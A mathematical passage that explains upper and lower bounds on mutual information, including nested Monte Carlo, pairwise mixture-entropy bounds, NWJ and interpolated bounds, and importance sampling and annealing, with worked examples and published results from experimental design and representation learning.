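The requirement is mild for a concept C with two values, because I(C;Z) never exceeds 0.693 nats. But if p(z|c) is known for both values, no batch is needed, because the finite sum gives the mutual information with no gap. The batch average is more useful when the source is the whole input X, but then the information can be large. The ImageNet encoder of Alemi and colleagues had a rate of 45 bits. If its mutual information were that high, the formula would require more than 100 trillion images.

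### The same bounds in experimental design

Statisticians also use this pair of bounds in Bayesian experimental design, which means choosing the experiment expected to provide the most information. Here the source is a set of unknown parameters, such as the infection rate of a disease, and the representation is the experiment's outcome. The mutual information between them is called the expected information gain.

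The conditional density is the likelihood, the probability of an outcome given the parameters. In many problems the experimenter writes it down as part of the model, so it is known. The marginal density of the outcome is the average of the likelihood over all possible parameters and is usually intractable. This is the same situation as with a stochastic encoder, except that the experimenter isn't limited to a fixed dataset and can draw as many parameter values as computing time allows.

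The standard method is nested Monte Carlo. An outer loop draws N pairs of parameters and outcomes. For each pair, an inner loop draws M new parameter values and averages the likelihood of the outcome over them. The estimate has the same expected value as the leave-one-out bound with K = M + 1. A batch reuses the same K sources for every sample, while nested Monte Carlo draws new ones.

Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2018), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, worked out how fast such estimates converge. For a smooth function of the inner average, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to

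$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{M^2}.$$

The 1/N term is sampling noise. The 1/M² term is the squared bias, which matches the gap formula above, where the gap shrinks as 1/(K − 1). With M fixed, increasing N eventually stops helping because the estimate converges to a wrong value. Since −ln is convex, Jensen's inequality puts that value above the true one, which is a flaw in an estimator but is what we want from an upper bound.

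The best division of a large computing budget sets N proportional to M². The typical error is then inversely proportional to the cube root of the budget, so halving the error takes eight times the computation, compared with four times for an ordinary average. The theorem assumes a function with bounded slope, and the logarithm's slope is unbounded near zero. But Rainforth and colleagues found the predicted rates in a test problem that used a logarithm. They also found that, with realistic budgets, it is better to use somewhat fewer outer samples than the theoretical optimum.

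They offer a shortcut for outcomes with only a few possible values, such as yes or no. The marginal probability of each outcome can be estimated once and reused, and the mean squared error then falls at the ordinary rate of 1/N. Nested estimation is therefore unnecessary if either variable takes only a few values, since we can use the finite sum over labels when that variable is the source and this shortcut when it is the representation.

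### Using the lower and upper bounds together

Foster and colleagues brought the contrastive lower bound into experimental design in 2020 as prior contrastive estimation. They started from the main weakness of the upper bound. If none of the inner samples could explain the outcome, the denominator is far too small and the log ratio is huge. Adding the parameters that produced the outcome to the inner samples prevents this and gives a lower bound.

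If the lower bound for one design is above the upper bound for another, the first design is better, even if neither one's exact information gain is known. In a drug-discovery problem, the best of the new designs had an information gain between 1.0835 and 1.0852 nats, while the experts' design was between 1.0191 and 1.0227. In a harder regression problem, the interval for one new method was 16.1 to 20.7 nats. It therefore beat an older approach, at 7.3 to 9.6, but could not be ranked against two other new methods with similar intervals.

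For experiments with several steps, researchers call the lower bound sPCE (sequential prior contrastive estimation) and the upper bound sNMC (sequential nested Monte Carlo). Both compare the likelihood of the whole sequence of outcomes under the true parameters with its average under extra parameter values drawn from the prior, called "contrastive" samples. Researchers still use both bounds regularly. *Step-DAD* (2025), which updates the design strategy partway through an experiment, uses the upper bound to evaluate strategies.

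*Bayesian Experimental Design via Score Matching* (Phillips, Kerrigan and Rainforth, 2026) reports both bounds, computed with between one and five million contrastive samples, for strategies that apply forces to a simulated mechanical system to learn its masses and lengths. *TestBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026) uses a billion contrastive samples and 2,048 outer samples. One of its tasks is to locate hidden signal sources from noisy measurements. The table gives some of the results.

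| Paper | Task and strategy | Lower bound (nats) | Upper bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | Pendulum, JointVarPost | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| Phillips and colleagues | Cart with a pole, JointVarPost | 7.20 | 7.22 |
| Phillips and colleagues | Two linked rods, JointVarPost | 11.99 | 13.37 |
| Kerrigan and colleagues | Hidden sources, RL-BOED | 12.188 | 12.190 |
| Kerrigan and colleagues | Hidden sources, ActionBED | 18.563 | 20.034 |

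The interval is negligible at 4 nats, but with a few million samples it is more than a nat wide at 12 nats. On a different task, a billion samples gave an almost exact answer at 12 nats, but the interval was again more than a nat wide at 19 nats. Assessing one strategy this way takes about two trillion likelihood evaluations. Even then, the lower bound cannot exceed the logarithm of a billion, or 20.7 nats.

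On the two linked rods, the intervals are too wide to show which strategy gains more information. Phillips and colleagues put their own method at 11.78 to 13.04 nats, which overlaps with the 11.99 to 13.37 of JointVarPost. They rank the methods by their lower bounds, which puts JointVarPost ahead. To avoid saturating the evaluation, they also set the measurement noise in these systems higher than earlier work had, which reduces the information and keeps the bounds usable.

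The cap on the lower bound also affects training. One method that Kerrigan and colleagues tested trains its strategy by maximising the lower bound with 2,000 contrastive samples, which limits the objective to 7.6 nats. The objective came close to this limit within the first hour of training, and after that it no longer separated good strategies from better ones. The finished strategy still gained over 14 nats when measured with a billion samples, so a bound that is too low to measure the information gain can still be useful for training. With training time fixed at three hours, raising the number of contrastive samples from 256 to 4,096 increased the information gain from about 12.6 to 14.6 nats, but raising it to 16,384 made no further difference.

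These results all concern maximising information, where a capped lower bound is safe because it underestimates it. Erasure requires a small upper bound, and a batch that is too small makes that bound too large to be useful.

### Drawing better comparison samples

Most contrastive samples are wasted when the information is large, because few parameter values drawn at random could have produced the observed outcome. Foster and colleagues reduce this waste by training a network to guess which parameters are plausible given the outcome. They draw the contrastive samples from that guess and reweight the likelihoods to correct for it:

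$$p(z) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{p(s_j)\,p(z|s_j)}{g(s_j|z)}, \qquad s_j \sim g(s|z).$$

If the guess g is the true distribution of s given z, every term in the sum equals p(z), and a single sample is enough. A poor guess still gives a valid upper bound, but the bound may be loose. The drug-discovery and regression intervals above come from this version.

The correction requires the density p(s), not just samples from it. Experimenters choose the prior over their parameters, so they know this density. Nobody knows the density p(x) of the images or sentences fed to a neural network, so the correction does not apply directly to representations. Annealing, which connects two distributions through a series of intermediate ones, is another remedy when the mutual information is large.

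Another way to reduce the burden is to target fewer unknowns. In *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening*, Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues (2026) train their design strategy only to identify which of many factors affect an experiment's result, and estimate the strengths of the effects afterwards. The likelihood also depends on the strengths and the noise level, but they choose a model in which those can be integrated out exactly, leaving a formula for the density of the outcomes given only the list of active factors. They apply the contrastive lower bound to that list, and suggest using the matching upper bound to check that the lower bound is tight.

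Concept erasure lacks this kind of density. The list of active factors corresponds to the concept, but for a neural network, no formula averages out everything else about the input. Even when the density for each list is known, the finite sum can be impractical. With 15 factors and their pairwise interactions, there are about 2^105 possible lists, so Lejeune Herman and colleagues still have to sample.

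### One run can fall below the true value

The leave-one-out bound holds on average over all possible batches. An estimate from one batch can be below the true mutual information, and with small batches it often is.

In the test case with K = 2, the two labels are the same half the time, and the estimate is then exactly zero. When the labels differ, the estimate is normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 2, so it falls below the true value of 0.337 about 12 per cent of the time. The average over batches is 1.000, but 56 per cent of batches give an estimate below the true value, so the result of a single batch cannot be relied on as an upper bound.

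Averaging over many independent batches fixes this if the estimates are well behaved. They may not be, because narrow conditional densities occasionally produce extremely large log ratios.

If we reduce the standard deviation of the noise in the test case from 1 to 0.01, the two bell curves become so narrow that Z almost perfectly determines the label, and the true mutual information is 0.693 nats. With batches of 11, about 99 per cent of the estimates are close to this value, between 0.6 and 0.8 nats. But in about 1 per cent of batches, one sample has a label that no other sample shares. Its denominator then contains only densities from the other curve, which is centred 200 standard deviations away, and the estimate for the batch jumps to about 1,800 nats. These rare batches raise the expected value of the estimate to about 20 nats.

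So the bound is useless here, because it is 20 nats and the label can carry only 0.693. Most individual runs look fine, though, so someone who averaged 30 batches would probably see no outlier and report about 0.75 nats with a small standard error. That figure happens to be close to the true mutual information, but it is not an estimate of the bound, and the proof that the bound lies above the mutual information does not apply to it.

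For any fixed K, the bound diverges as the conditional density narrows to a point. With a Gaussian encoder that adds noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of a mean vector μ(x), the bound for K = 2 is

$$U_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\mu(x)-\mu(x')\|^2\right]}{2\sigma^2},$$

where x and x′ are two independent inputs. Halving σ quadruples this, while the mutual information rises by at most 0.693 nats per coordinate. A larger batch lowers the bound by making a close neighbour more likely. But unless other sources share exactly the same mean, the nearest one is still some distance away, and the bound still grows as 1/σ².

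### What happened when the bound was a training penalty

Cheng and colleagues tried the leave-one-out bound in the setting that seems to suit it best. They repeated the MNIST experiment of Alemi and colleagues, with a Gaussian encoder and a penalty on the information that the code keeps about the image. The encoder's density was known, so the bound was valid and they could try different bounds in the penalty.

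The rate with a standard normal q gave an error rate of 1.13 per cent. Three lower bounds used as penalties gave between 1.17 and 1.29 per cent. The leave-one-out bound gave no result because training failed, which Cheng and colleagues attributed to numerical instability.

They do not identify the step that causes the instability, but the behaviour with narrow densities suggests one. A classifier works better when the codes for different images are far apart relative to the noise. Beyond about 14 standard deviations, the single-precision arithmetic that neural networks commonly use rounds the exponential factor in a normal density to zero. If this happens for all the other images in the batch, the denominator is zero and the log ratio is infinite. Working with logarithms throughout avoids the rounding, but the penalty can still be very large.

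Training did work with their own bound, CLUB, and gave an error rate of 1.12 per cent when CLUB used the known density. CLUB replaces the log of the average density with the average of the log densities. In expectation, it equals the leave-one-out bound with K = 2, so it is never tighter than the leave-one-out bound with a larger batch. It still gave the more stable penalty, so tightness is not all that matters in training. CLUB was also faster to compute than the leave-one-out bound, which was the slowest of the methods they compared in a separate speed test with batches of 32 to 512.

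This was one experiment on one dataset in 2020, and it does not show that the bound always fails in training. Poole and colleagues had trained a network with it successfully the year before. They wanted the coordinates of a code to be independent of each other, so they penalised the total correlation, a measure of the dependence among them. If the encoder adds noise to each coordinate independently, this equals

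$$\sum_i I(X;Z_i) - I(X;Z).$$

They bounded each term in the sum from above with the leave-one-out bound and the last term from below, so the whole expression is an upper bound. On simple images of white shapes, the network learned separate coordinates for horizontal position, vertical position and size, but not for rotation. Each leave-one-out bound covered a single coordinate, and close neighbours in a batch are much easier to find for one coordinate than for a whole code.

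## Can the entropy of a mixture be bounded without sampling?

The leave-one-out bound holds only on average, so a single run can fall below the true mutual information. No sampling is needed when the marginal is a finite mixture, meaning a weighted sum of finitely many known densities. *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances* (Kolchinsky and Tracey, 2017) bounds the entropy of a mixture using the distances between pairs of its components. Normal components have exact formulas for these distances, so the bound follows from their means and covariances.

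The mutual information I(C;Z) between a label C and a representation Z is h(Z) − h(Z|C). The conditional entropy h(Z|C) is easy to compute here because it is the weighted average of the components' entropies. The entropy h(Z) is harder to compute because it involves the logarithm of a sum of densities, and it has no exact formula even for two normal components. Subtracting h(Z|C) from an upper bound on h(Z) gives an upper bound on I(C;Z).

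### The pairwise formula

Write c_i for the probability of label i and p_i for the density of Z given that label. The upper bound is

$$I(C;Z) \le -\sum_i c_i \ln \sum_j c_j\, e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p_i\|p_j)}.$$

For each label i, the inner sum adds the probabilities of all labels, giving less weight to those whose densities are farther from p_i. If every label has the same density, the sum is 1 and the bound is zero.

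To prove the bound, write the mutual information in a similar form:

$$I(C;Z) = -\sum_i c_i\,\mathbb{E}_{p_i}\left[\ln\sum_j c_j\,e^{-\ell_{ij}(z)}\right], \qquad \ell_{ij}(z)=\ln\frac{p_i(z)}{p_j(z)}.$$

This is exact, since the inner sum equals p(z)/p_i(z). The average of ℓ_ij over draws from p_i is KL(p_i‖p_j). The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex in the exponents, so by Jensen's inequality, replacing each ℓ_ij with its average can only lower the logarithm's expected value. Because the logarithm has a minus sign in front, the replacement can only raise the result.

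The bound also never exceeds H(C). The divergence of a density from itself is zero, so the j = i term is c_i, and the inner sum is at least c_i. Its negative logarithm is then at most −ln c_i, which averages to H(C). The rate and the leave-one-out bound can exceed H(C), and both did in some versions of the two-Gaussian test case.

Replacing the KL divergence with the Bhattacharyya distance,

$$\mathrm{BD}(p_i,p_j) = -\ln\int\sqrt{p_i(z)\,p_j(z)}\,dz,$$

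turns the formula into a lower bound. Kolchinsky and Tracey prove this for a whole family of distances, the Chernoff α-divergences. The Bhattacharyya distance gives the tightest bound in the family when the components are symmetric and differ only in location.

For two normal densities with means μ_i and μ_j and the same noise variance σ² in every coordinate, the KL divergence is ‖μ_i − μ_j‖²/(2σ²), and the Bhattacharyya distance is a quarter of that.

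### The test case, and a comparison with a single normal density

In the two-Gaussian test case, the KL divergence between the two bell curves is 2 nats and the Bhattacharyya distance is 0.5. The two bounds are

$$-\ln\frac{1+e^{-0.5}}{2} = 0.219, \qquad -\ln\frac{1+e^{-2}}{2} = 0.566,$$

on either side of the true 0.337 nats. The upper bound is better than the trivial 0.693 but much worse than the 0.347 from the best single normal q. The table shows how this comparison changes as the two means move apart, with the noise variance fixed at 1.

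| Means | Pairwise lower bound | True I(C;Z) | Pairwise upper bound | Rate with the best normal q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0.061 | 0.111 | 0.219 | 0.112 |
| ±1 | 0.219 | 0.337 | 0.566 | 0.347 |
| ±3 | 0.682 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 1.151 |

The pairwise upper bound is about twice the true value when the components nearly coincide, but a single normal density then fits the marginal almost perfectly. As the components move far apart, the single normal fits poorly and the pairwise bound approaches the true value. The pairwise bound becomes the tighter of the two once the means are beyond about ±1.73, where it is already 0.691 nats, barely below H(C). For this kind of label, the smaller of H(C) and the single-normal rate is never more than 0.003 nats above the pairwise bound.

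Averaging the exact log ratio over sampled pairs also does better, since it has no gap. The pairwise formula is more attractive during training, because it has no sampling noise and is differentiable in the components' means and covariances. It is also more useful with many labels when some share nearly the same density.

For a known mixture, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB) of Cheng and colleagues is the average KL divergence over all pairs of labels. In the test case it is 1.0 nat, a looser bound than H(C). By Jensen's inequality, it is never below the pairwise bound.

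### Simulations with 100 components

Kolchinsky and Tracey tested both bounds on mixtures of 100 normal components, mostly in 10 dimensions, and estimated the true entropy by sampling. With equal weights, H(C) is ln 100, or 4.61 nats.

They first varied how far apart the components were, drawing the means at random and giving every component the same covariance. Both bounds approached the true value at the two extremes. When the means almost coincide, Z carries no information about the component. When they are very far apart, Z identifies the component, and the mutual information is 4.61 nats.

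The bounds are loose in between. A limiting case with an exact answer shows by how much. Suppose there are infinitely many components, with means drawn from a normal distribution of variance v in each of d dimensions, and the noise variance is 1. The true mutual information is (d/2) ln(1 + v), and the pairwise upper bound exceeds it by

$$\frac{d}{2}\cdot\frac{v}{1+v}.$$

For d = 10 and v = 1, the lower bound is 2.12 nats, the true value is 3.47 and the upper bound is 5.97. The upper bound's excess over the true value can approach half a nat per dimension. With only 100 components, the excess is smaller because the upper bound cannot exceed 4.61 nats.

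In a second experiment, they varied how similar the components' covariances were. The bounds were accurate when the covariances were very different, because this also makes components easy to tell apart. As the covariances became equal, the results approached those of the first experiment at a moderate spread. They also varied the number of dimensions from 1 to 60. Randomly placed components move further apart as dimensions are added, which improves both bounds.

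The experiment most favourable to the pairwise formula grouped the 100 components into five clusters of identical components. When the clusters are far apart, Z determines the cluster but carries no information about which member produced it. The true mutual information is then the entropy of the cluster label, about ln 5 (1.61 nats), so H(C) is about 3 nats too high. Both pairwise bounds are exact in this limit because distances are zero within a cluster and effectively infinite between clusters, which makes the inner sum for each component the total weight of its cluster.

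The KL version has a weakness for mixtures of uniform densities. The KL divergence from p_i to p_j is infinite if p_i puts any probability where p_j has none. This happens whenever two boxes of equal size do not coincide exactly, however much they overlap. Every term except j = i then vanishes, and the upper bound reduces to H(C).

The effect appears in a mixture of two equally weighted uniform distributions on intervals of length 1 that overlap by half. Half the observations land in the overlap and give no information about the label, while the other half identify it, so the true mutual information is 0.347 nats. The KL version gives 0.693, the same as if the intervals did not overlap. The Bhattacharyya version accounts for the overlap and gives 0.288, but it is a lower bound and cannot replace the missing upper bound.

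### A mixture built from a sample is not the population

The pairwise formula bounds the information in whichever mixture a researcher supplies. If the source is a concept label with a known density for each value, the mixture of those densities is the true marginal. If the source is continuous, such as the input X, the researcher has to approximate it first, and the result may no longer bound the true information.

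A 2018 revision of the paper by Kolchinsky and Tracey corrects its section on mutual information to account for part of this problem. Suppose a mixture describes the distribution of X, and J is the component that X came from. Then

$$I(X;Z) = I(J;Z) + \big[h(Z|J) - h(Z|X)\big].$$

The pairwise formula bounds only I(J;Z). The term in brackets is the information that Z carries about where X lies within its component, and the correction adds it. (The journal's own notice, Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Correction*, is about something else: the formula for the lower bound when normal components have equal covariances.)

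The missing term can be large. In the two-Gaussian test case, suppose X is C plus normal noise of variance 0.99, and the encoder adds only the remaining 0.01. The distribution of Z given C has not changed, so the pairwise bound on I(C;Z) is still 0.566 nats. But the term in brackets is ½ ln 100, or 2.303 nats. The true I(X;Z) is 2.64 nats, and a valid upper bound on it is 0.566 + 2.303 = 2.87 nats.

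A common shortcut removes the extra term but changes what the formula bounds. The researcher places one component at each of N sampled inputs, with the encoder's noise as its width. Each component then contains a single input, so the term in brackets is zero. The formula now bounds the information that Z carries about which of the N sampled inputs produced it. Averaged over samples, this information equals the contrastive lower bound with K = N, which cannot exceed ln N.

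In the normal example with 10 dimensions, noise of variance 1 and means of variance 100, the true mutual information is 5 ln 101, or 23.1 nats. A mixture built from 100 sampled inputs gives a pairwise bound of at most 4.61 nats, which is not an upper bound on the true value.

The pairwise formula puts an upper bound on a quantity that tends to be too low, so the result can be above or below the population value. In the same example with means of variance 1, a large enough sample gives nearly 5.97 nats, while the true value is 3.47.

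Collecting more data reduces sampling error, but the amount needed can be very large. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) studies the entropy of a variable after normal noise is added, which is the h(Z) needed here. It proves that, for a fixed noise level, the number of samples needed to guarantee a given accuracy over a broad class of distributions grows exponentially with the dimension d. More noise makes the exponent smaller, and with sufficiently small noise the number grows at least in proportion to 2^d/d. This is a worst-case result, so a particular distribution may need fewer samples, but a researcher who has only samples cannot assume that it does.

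### The nonlinear information bottleneck

*Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Wolpert, 2017) uses the pairwise formula as a training penalty. The method replaces the rate in the variational information bottleneck with this formula, so there is no variational marginal to choose.

Their 2017 version approximated the distribution of the noiseless codes by a mixture with one normal component per training example. It fitted the width η of those components to the data, and the penalty included the extra term (d/2) ln((η² + σ²)/σ²) for the information inside each component. The journal version, Kolchinsky, Tracey and Wolpert (2019), in *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck*, drops the fitted width because good performance did not require it. For an encoder that computes f(x) and adds normal noise of variance σ², the penalty on a batch of N inputs is based on

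$$\hat I = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_j)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The mixture here is the sample mixture, so the result is an upper bound for the batch, not for the population. N was 256 in the experiments, which limits the penalty to 5.55 nats. Computing the bound takes about N² distance calculations per batch, compared with N evaluations for the rate. Kolchinsky and colleagues warn against small batches when the code has many dimensions.

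The limit on the penalty can also hinder training. If the noise is too small at the start, all the codes in the batch are many standard deviations apart, and the penalty is almost exactly ln N. Moving the codes slightly closer together then barely changes the penalty, so it gives the network no useful gradient for compression. The leave-one-out bound has the opposite problem, since it grows without limit as the noise shrinks. Kolchinsky and colleagues started with a noise variance of 1 and let training adjust it. They report that starting values across several orders of magnitude also worked.

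They compared their method with the variational information bottleneck on two image datasets and one dataset of house prices, using a code of five numbers. Both methods penalised the square of their information estimate because, when the input fully determines the label, changing the weight on an unsquared penalty does not trace out the full trade-off between compression and prediction. The table shows the estimated information about Y on test data when I(X;Z) was log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which is just enough to identify one of ten equally common classes. They measured I(X;Z) separately by sampling, so the comparison does not depend on either penalty being tight.

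| Dataset | Pairwise penalty (bits) | Rate penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.99 | 2.88 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| California house prices | 1.13 | 1.07 |

The pairwise penalty performed slightly better each time. It also produced tighter clusters of codes on the image datasets. On house prices, its code was almost one-dimensional, with 99.8 per cent of the variance along a single direction, compared with 69 per cent for the rate penalty. Judging by the formulas, this may be because moving two well-separated clusters further apart adds almost nothing to the pairwise penalty, whereas a rate with a standard normal q keeps growing as codes move away from zero.

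That q is also the simplest available, so the results do not show that the pairwise penalty would beat a rate with a learned mixture. Both methods used the same noise level for every input, while Alemi and colleagues' original encoder adjusted it to the input. In the 2017 version, Kolchinsky and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the variational method's published results with their own implementation, even after corresponding extensively with its inventors.

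## What do interpolated bounds interpolate, and which are upper bounds?

The best-known interpolated bound, which Poole and colleagues call I_α, interpolates between two lower bounds on mutual information, the contrastive bound (InfoNCE) and the NWJ bound (named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan). It is a lower bound for every setting of α, so it cannot put an upper limit on what a representation reveals. Interpolating between two upper bounds gives an upper bound. Annealing interpolates between probability distributions instead, and gives both lower and upper bounds, which can stay close together even when the information is hundreds of nats.

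### The NWJ bound, and two bounds from one q

The NWJ bound comes from the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1. For any positive function g(s,z), set x = g(s,z)p(z)/p(z|s) and average over the joint distribution of source and representation. Rearranging gives

$$I(S;Z) \ge 1 + \mathbb{E}_{p(s,z)}\left[\ln g(s,z)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{p(s)p(z)}\left[g(s,z)\right].$$

The last average is over independent pairs, which a researcher can make by matching each representation with a source from another sample. The bound is tight when g is the density ratio p(z|s)/p(z).

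Usually a neural network has to learn g as a function of both variables. If the conditional density is known, Poole and colleagues set g = p(z|s)/q(z), which leaves only the variational marginal q(z) to learn. The second term is then the rate R, and the bound becomes

$$R - \chi^2(p(z)\,\|\,q(z)) \le I(S;Z) \le R, \qquad \chi^2(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\right] - 1.$$

The chi-squared divergence χ² is another measure of how badly q approximates p. It depends on the unknown p(z), but we can estimate it without bias because averaging p(z|s)/q(z) over independent pairs gives the same result as averaging p(z)/q(z).

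A single q therefore gives both a lower and an upper bound. The table shows these bounds for the two-Gaussian test case, where the true value is 0.337 nats.

| Variational marginal q(z) | Lower bound, R − χ² (nats) | Upper bound, R (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | −0.043 | 0.500 |
| N(0, 2) | 0.328 | 0.347 |
| N(0, 10) | 0.120 | 0.751 |
| N(1, 1) | −12.400 | 1.000 |
| The true marginal | 0.337 | 0.337 |

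With N(0, 2), the two bounds are 0.019 nats apart and the true value is near the middle. This is typical of a good q, because χ² is about twice the KL divergence when two distributions are close. A bad q can loosen either bound more than the other, depending on what is wrong with it. N(0, 10) is too spread out, and its upper bound is further from the true value than its lower bound. N(1, 1) puts little probability around −1, where half of the representations are, and its lower bound falls far below the true value because χ² squares the density ratio there.

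Unlike the upper bound, the NWJ lower bound does not require a normalised q, so we can improve it by multiplying q by a constant. The best constant is 1 + χ², which raises the lower bound to R − ln(1 + χ²). For N(0, 1), the bound rises from −0.043 to 0.066 nats. But sample estimates of this bound are too high on average, because the average is now inside a logarithm and, by Jensen's inequality, the estimated logarithm is too low on average. Poole and colleagues make the same objection to MINE, a popular neural estimator, noting that its sample estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds.

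Minimising R is also a standard statistical task. The q with the lowest rate is the maximum-likelihood fit to the marginal, as the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) points out.

### What I_α interpolates

InfoNCE uses the batch average m(z), which includes the sample's own source, as its denominator where the NWJ bound with a known conditional uses q(z). I_α mixes the two. For K independent sources, of which s₁ produced z, the denominator is

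$$d_\alpha(z) = \alpha\, m(z) + (1-\alpha)\, q(z),$$

and the bound is

$$I_\alpha = 1 + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z|s_1)}{d_\alpha(z)}\right] - \mathbb{E}'\left[\frac{p(z|s_1)}{d_\alpha(z)}\right],$$

where E′ averages over representations drawn independently of all K sources. This is the NWJ bound with g = p(z|s₁)/d_α(z). Here g also depends on the other sources, but they are independent of s₁ and z and add no information, so the proof still holds.

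At α = 0 the batch average disappears, leaving R − χ². At α = 1 the last term averages exactly 1 and cancels the first, leaving InfoNCE. In between, the denominator is at least αp(z|s₁)/K, so the log ratio cannot exceed ln(K/α). Poole and colleagues give this as the cap on I_α, but the other two terms can add as much as 1 nat when the information is very large and α is below 1. With a batch of 64, ln(K/α) is 4.16 at α = 1 and 8.76 at α = 0.01.

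Interpolating between InfoNCE and the NWJ bound is useful because they fail in different ways. InfoNCE varies little between batches but is too low when the information is large. The NWJ bound has no cap, but its last term can vary enormously between batches. Even when q is the true marginal, the ratio p(z|s)/p(z) has a variance of at least e^I − 1 over independent pairs. For Poole and colleagues' pair of variables with 20 correlated normal coordinates each, the variance is e^(2I) − 1, or about 485 million at 10 nats. Nearly all of the average then comes from pairs so rare that a batch of ordinary size is unlikely to contain any. Without them, the last term is near 0 instead of 1, and the estimate of the NWJ lower bound is about 1 nat too high.

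Poole and colleagues found that I_α could have a lower mean squared error than either of the bounds it interpolates between. Values of α near 1 gave the most accurate training gradients when batches were small and mutual information was low, and values near 0 did when both were large. They also tried a plain weighted average of the two bounds and a denominator that multiplied m and q instead of adding them, but neither performed as well as I_α.

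The table shows their 2019 results on the 20-coordinate problem after a search over network designs, learning rates and batch sizes.

| Lower bound | True value 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, learned scoring function | 1.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| NWJ, learned scoring function | 1.6 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| I_α, learned scoring function | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
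| InfoNCE, known conditional density | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| NWJ, known conditional density | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

Knowing the conditional density made the NWJ estimate match the true value at every level. The problem favours this method because the marginal is also a normal density, which is easy to learn. InfoNCE did worse with the known density than with a learned function. At equal batch sizes, only sampling noise could cause this, so the run with the known density probably used a smaller batch. The search covered sizes from 64 to 512, and 4.8 is close to ln 128, the upper limit of InfoNCE at batch size 128.

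### An interpolated upper bound

Poole and colleagues interpolate only lower bounds, but the same mixture gives an upper bound if the batch average leaves out the sample's own source. Let q_i be the leave-one-out average for sample i, and use the mixture αq_i + (1 − α)q as the variational marginal:

$$U_{K,\alpha} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{p(z_i|s_i)}{\alpha\, q_i(z_i) + (1-\alpha)\, q(z_i)}\right].$$

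The mixture is normalised and does not depend on s_i or z_i, so U_{K,α} is a rate and therefore an upper bound on I(S;Z). No correction term is necessary.

Two inequalities compare it with the separate bounds, the leave-one-out bound U_K and the rate R. The function −ln is convex, so by Jensen's inequality

$$-\ln\big(\alpha q_i + (1-\alpha) q\big) \le -\alpha \ln q_i - (1-\alpha)\ln q.$$

Adding ln p(z_i|s_i) to both sides and averaging gives

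$$U_{K,\alpha} \le \alpha\, U_K + (1-\alpha)\, R.$$

The mixture is also at least as large as each of its two parts, αq_i and (1 − α)q, so

$$U_{K,\alpha} \le U_K - \ln\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad U_{K,\alpha} \le R - \ln(1-\alpha).$$

With α = ½, the interpolated bound is at most 0.693 nats above the better of the two, and the researcher doesn't need to know in advance which is better.

An interpolated bound can also be lower than both of the bounds it interpolates. In the test case with K = 3, the leave-one-out bound is 0.668 nats and the rate with q = N(0, 1) is 0.500 nats. Mixing the batch average and q equally gives 0.441 nats. The batch average sometimes misses one of the two bell curves, and q then adds density where that curve should be. When the batch includes both curves, its average fits better than q.

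The mixture helps most where the leave-one-out bound is very loose. In the test case with a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the leave-one-out bound for a batch of 11 was about 20 nats, because of rare samples whose label no other sample shares. The rate with q = N(0, 1) is 4.6 nats. A mixture that gives q a weight of 1 per cent and the batch average 99 per cent has a bound of about 0.77 nats, compared with the true value of 0.693. A sample with an unshared label now contributes about 9 nats instead of 20,000, because its denominator cannot fall below 0.01q(z).

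The result is still slightly above H(C), so it does not improve on the trivial bound for the label. The mixture also still needs a good q or a large batch when the information is high. If both separate bounds are 50 nats too high, the guarantees above do not rule out the mixture also being 50 nats too high.

### Importance sampling and its limits

If we know the conditional density, bounding mutual information comes down to estimating ln p(z), because

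$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln p(z|s)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\ln p(z)\right]$$

and the first average is easy to estimate. An underestimate of ln p(z) gives an upper bound on the information, and an overestimate gives a lower bound.

Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds*, use this to organise many existing bounds. One group of bounds uses importance sampling, as Foster and colleagues did in experimental design. The sources come from a proposal g(s|z), and weights correct for the proposal. This gives an upper bound on I(S;Z). If the sample also includes the source that produced z, the result is a lower bound. These are the importance-weighted, or IWAE, bounds, named after the importance-weighted autoencoder.

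If the proposal is just the source distribution p(s), the lower bound is InfoNCE with a known conditional, and the upper bound has the same expected value as the leave-one-out bound with one more source. A better proposal improves both, but Brekelmans and colleagues prove that increasing the number of samples from 1 to K raises the lower bound by at most ln K. The upper bound has no such limit on its improvement. For an accurate estimate, however, it too generally needs a number of samples that grows as

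$$\exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(p(s|z)\,\|\,g(s|z))\big).$$

When g is p(s), the exponent averages to I(S;Z), which is the same exponential cost as for the batch bounds.

### Annealing along a path

Annealing avoids the single large jump from p(s) to the much narrower p(s|z). Neal introduced the method in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, which notes that Jarzynski had independently described essentially the same technique for estimating free energy in physics. The usual path between the two distributions is

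$$\pi_\beta(s|z) \propto p(s)\,p(z|s)^\beta.$$

At β = 0 this is the source distribution, which does not depend on z. At β = 1 it is p(s|z), the distribution of sources given z. For β between 0 and 1, z affects the distribution less than it does at β = 1.

For a given z, the forward procedure with T steps is as follows:

1. Draw s from p(s) and set β to 0.
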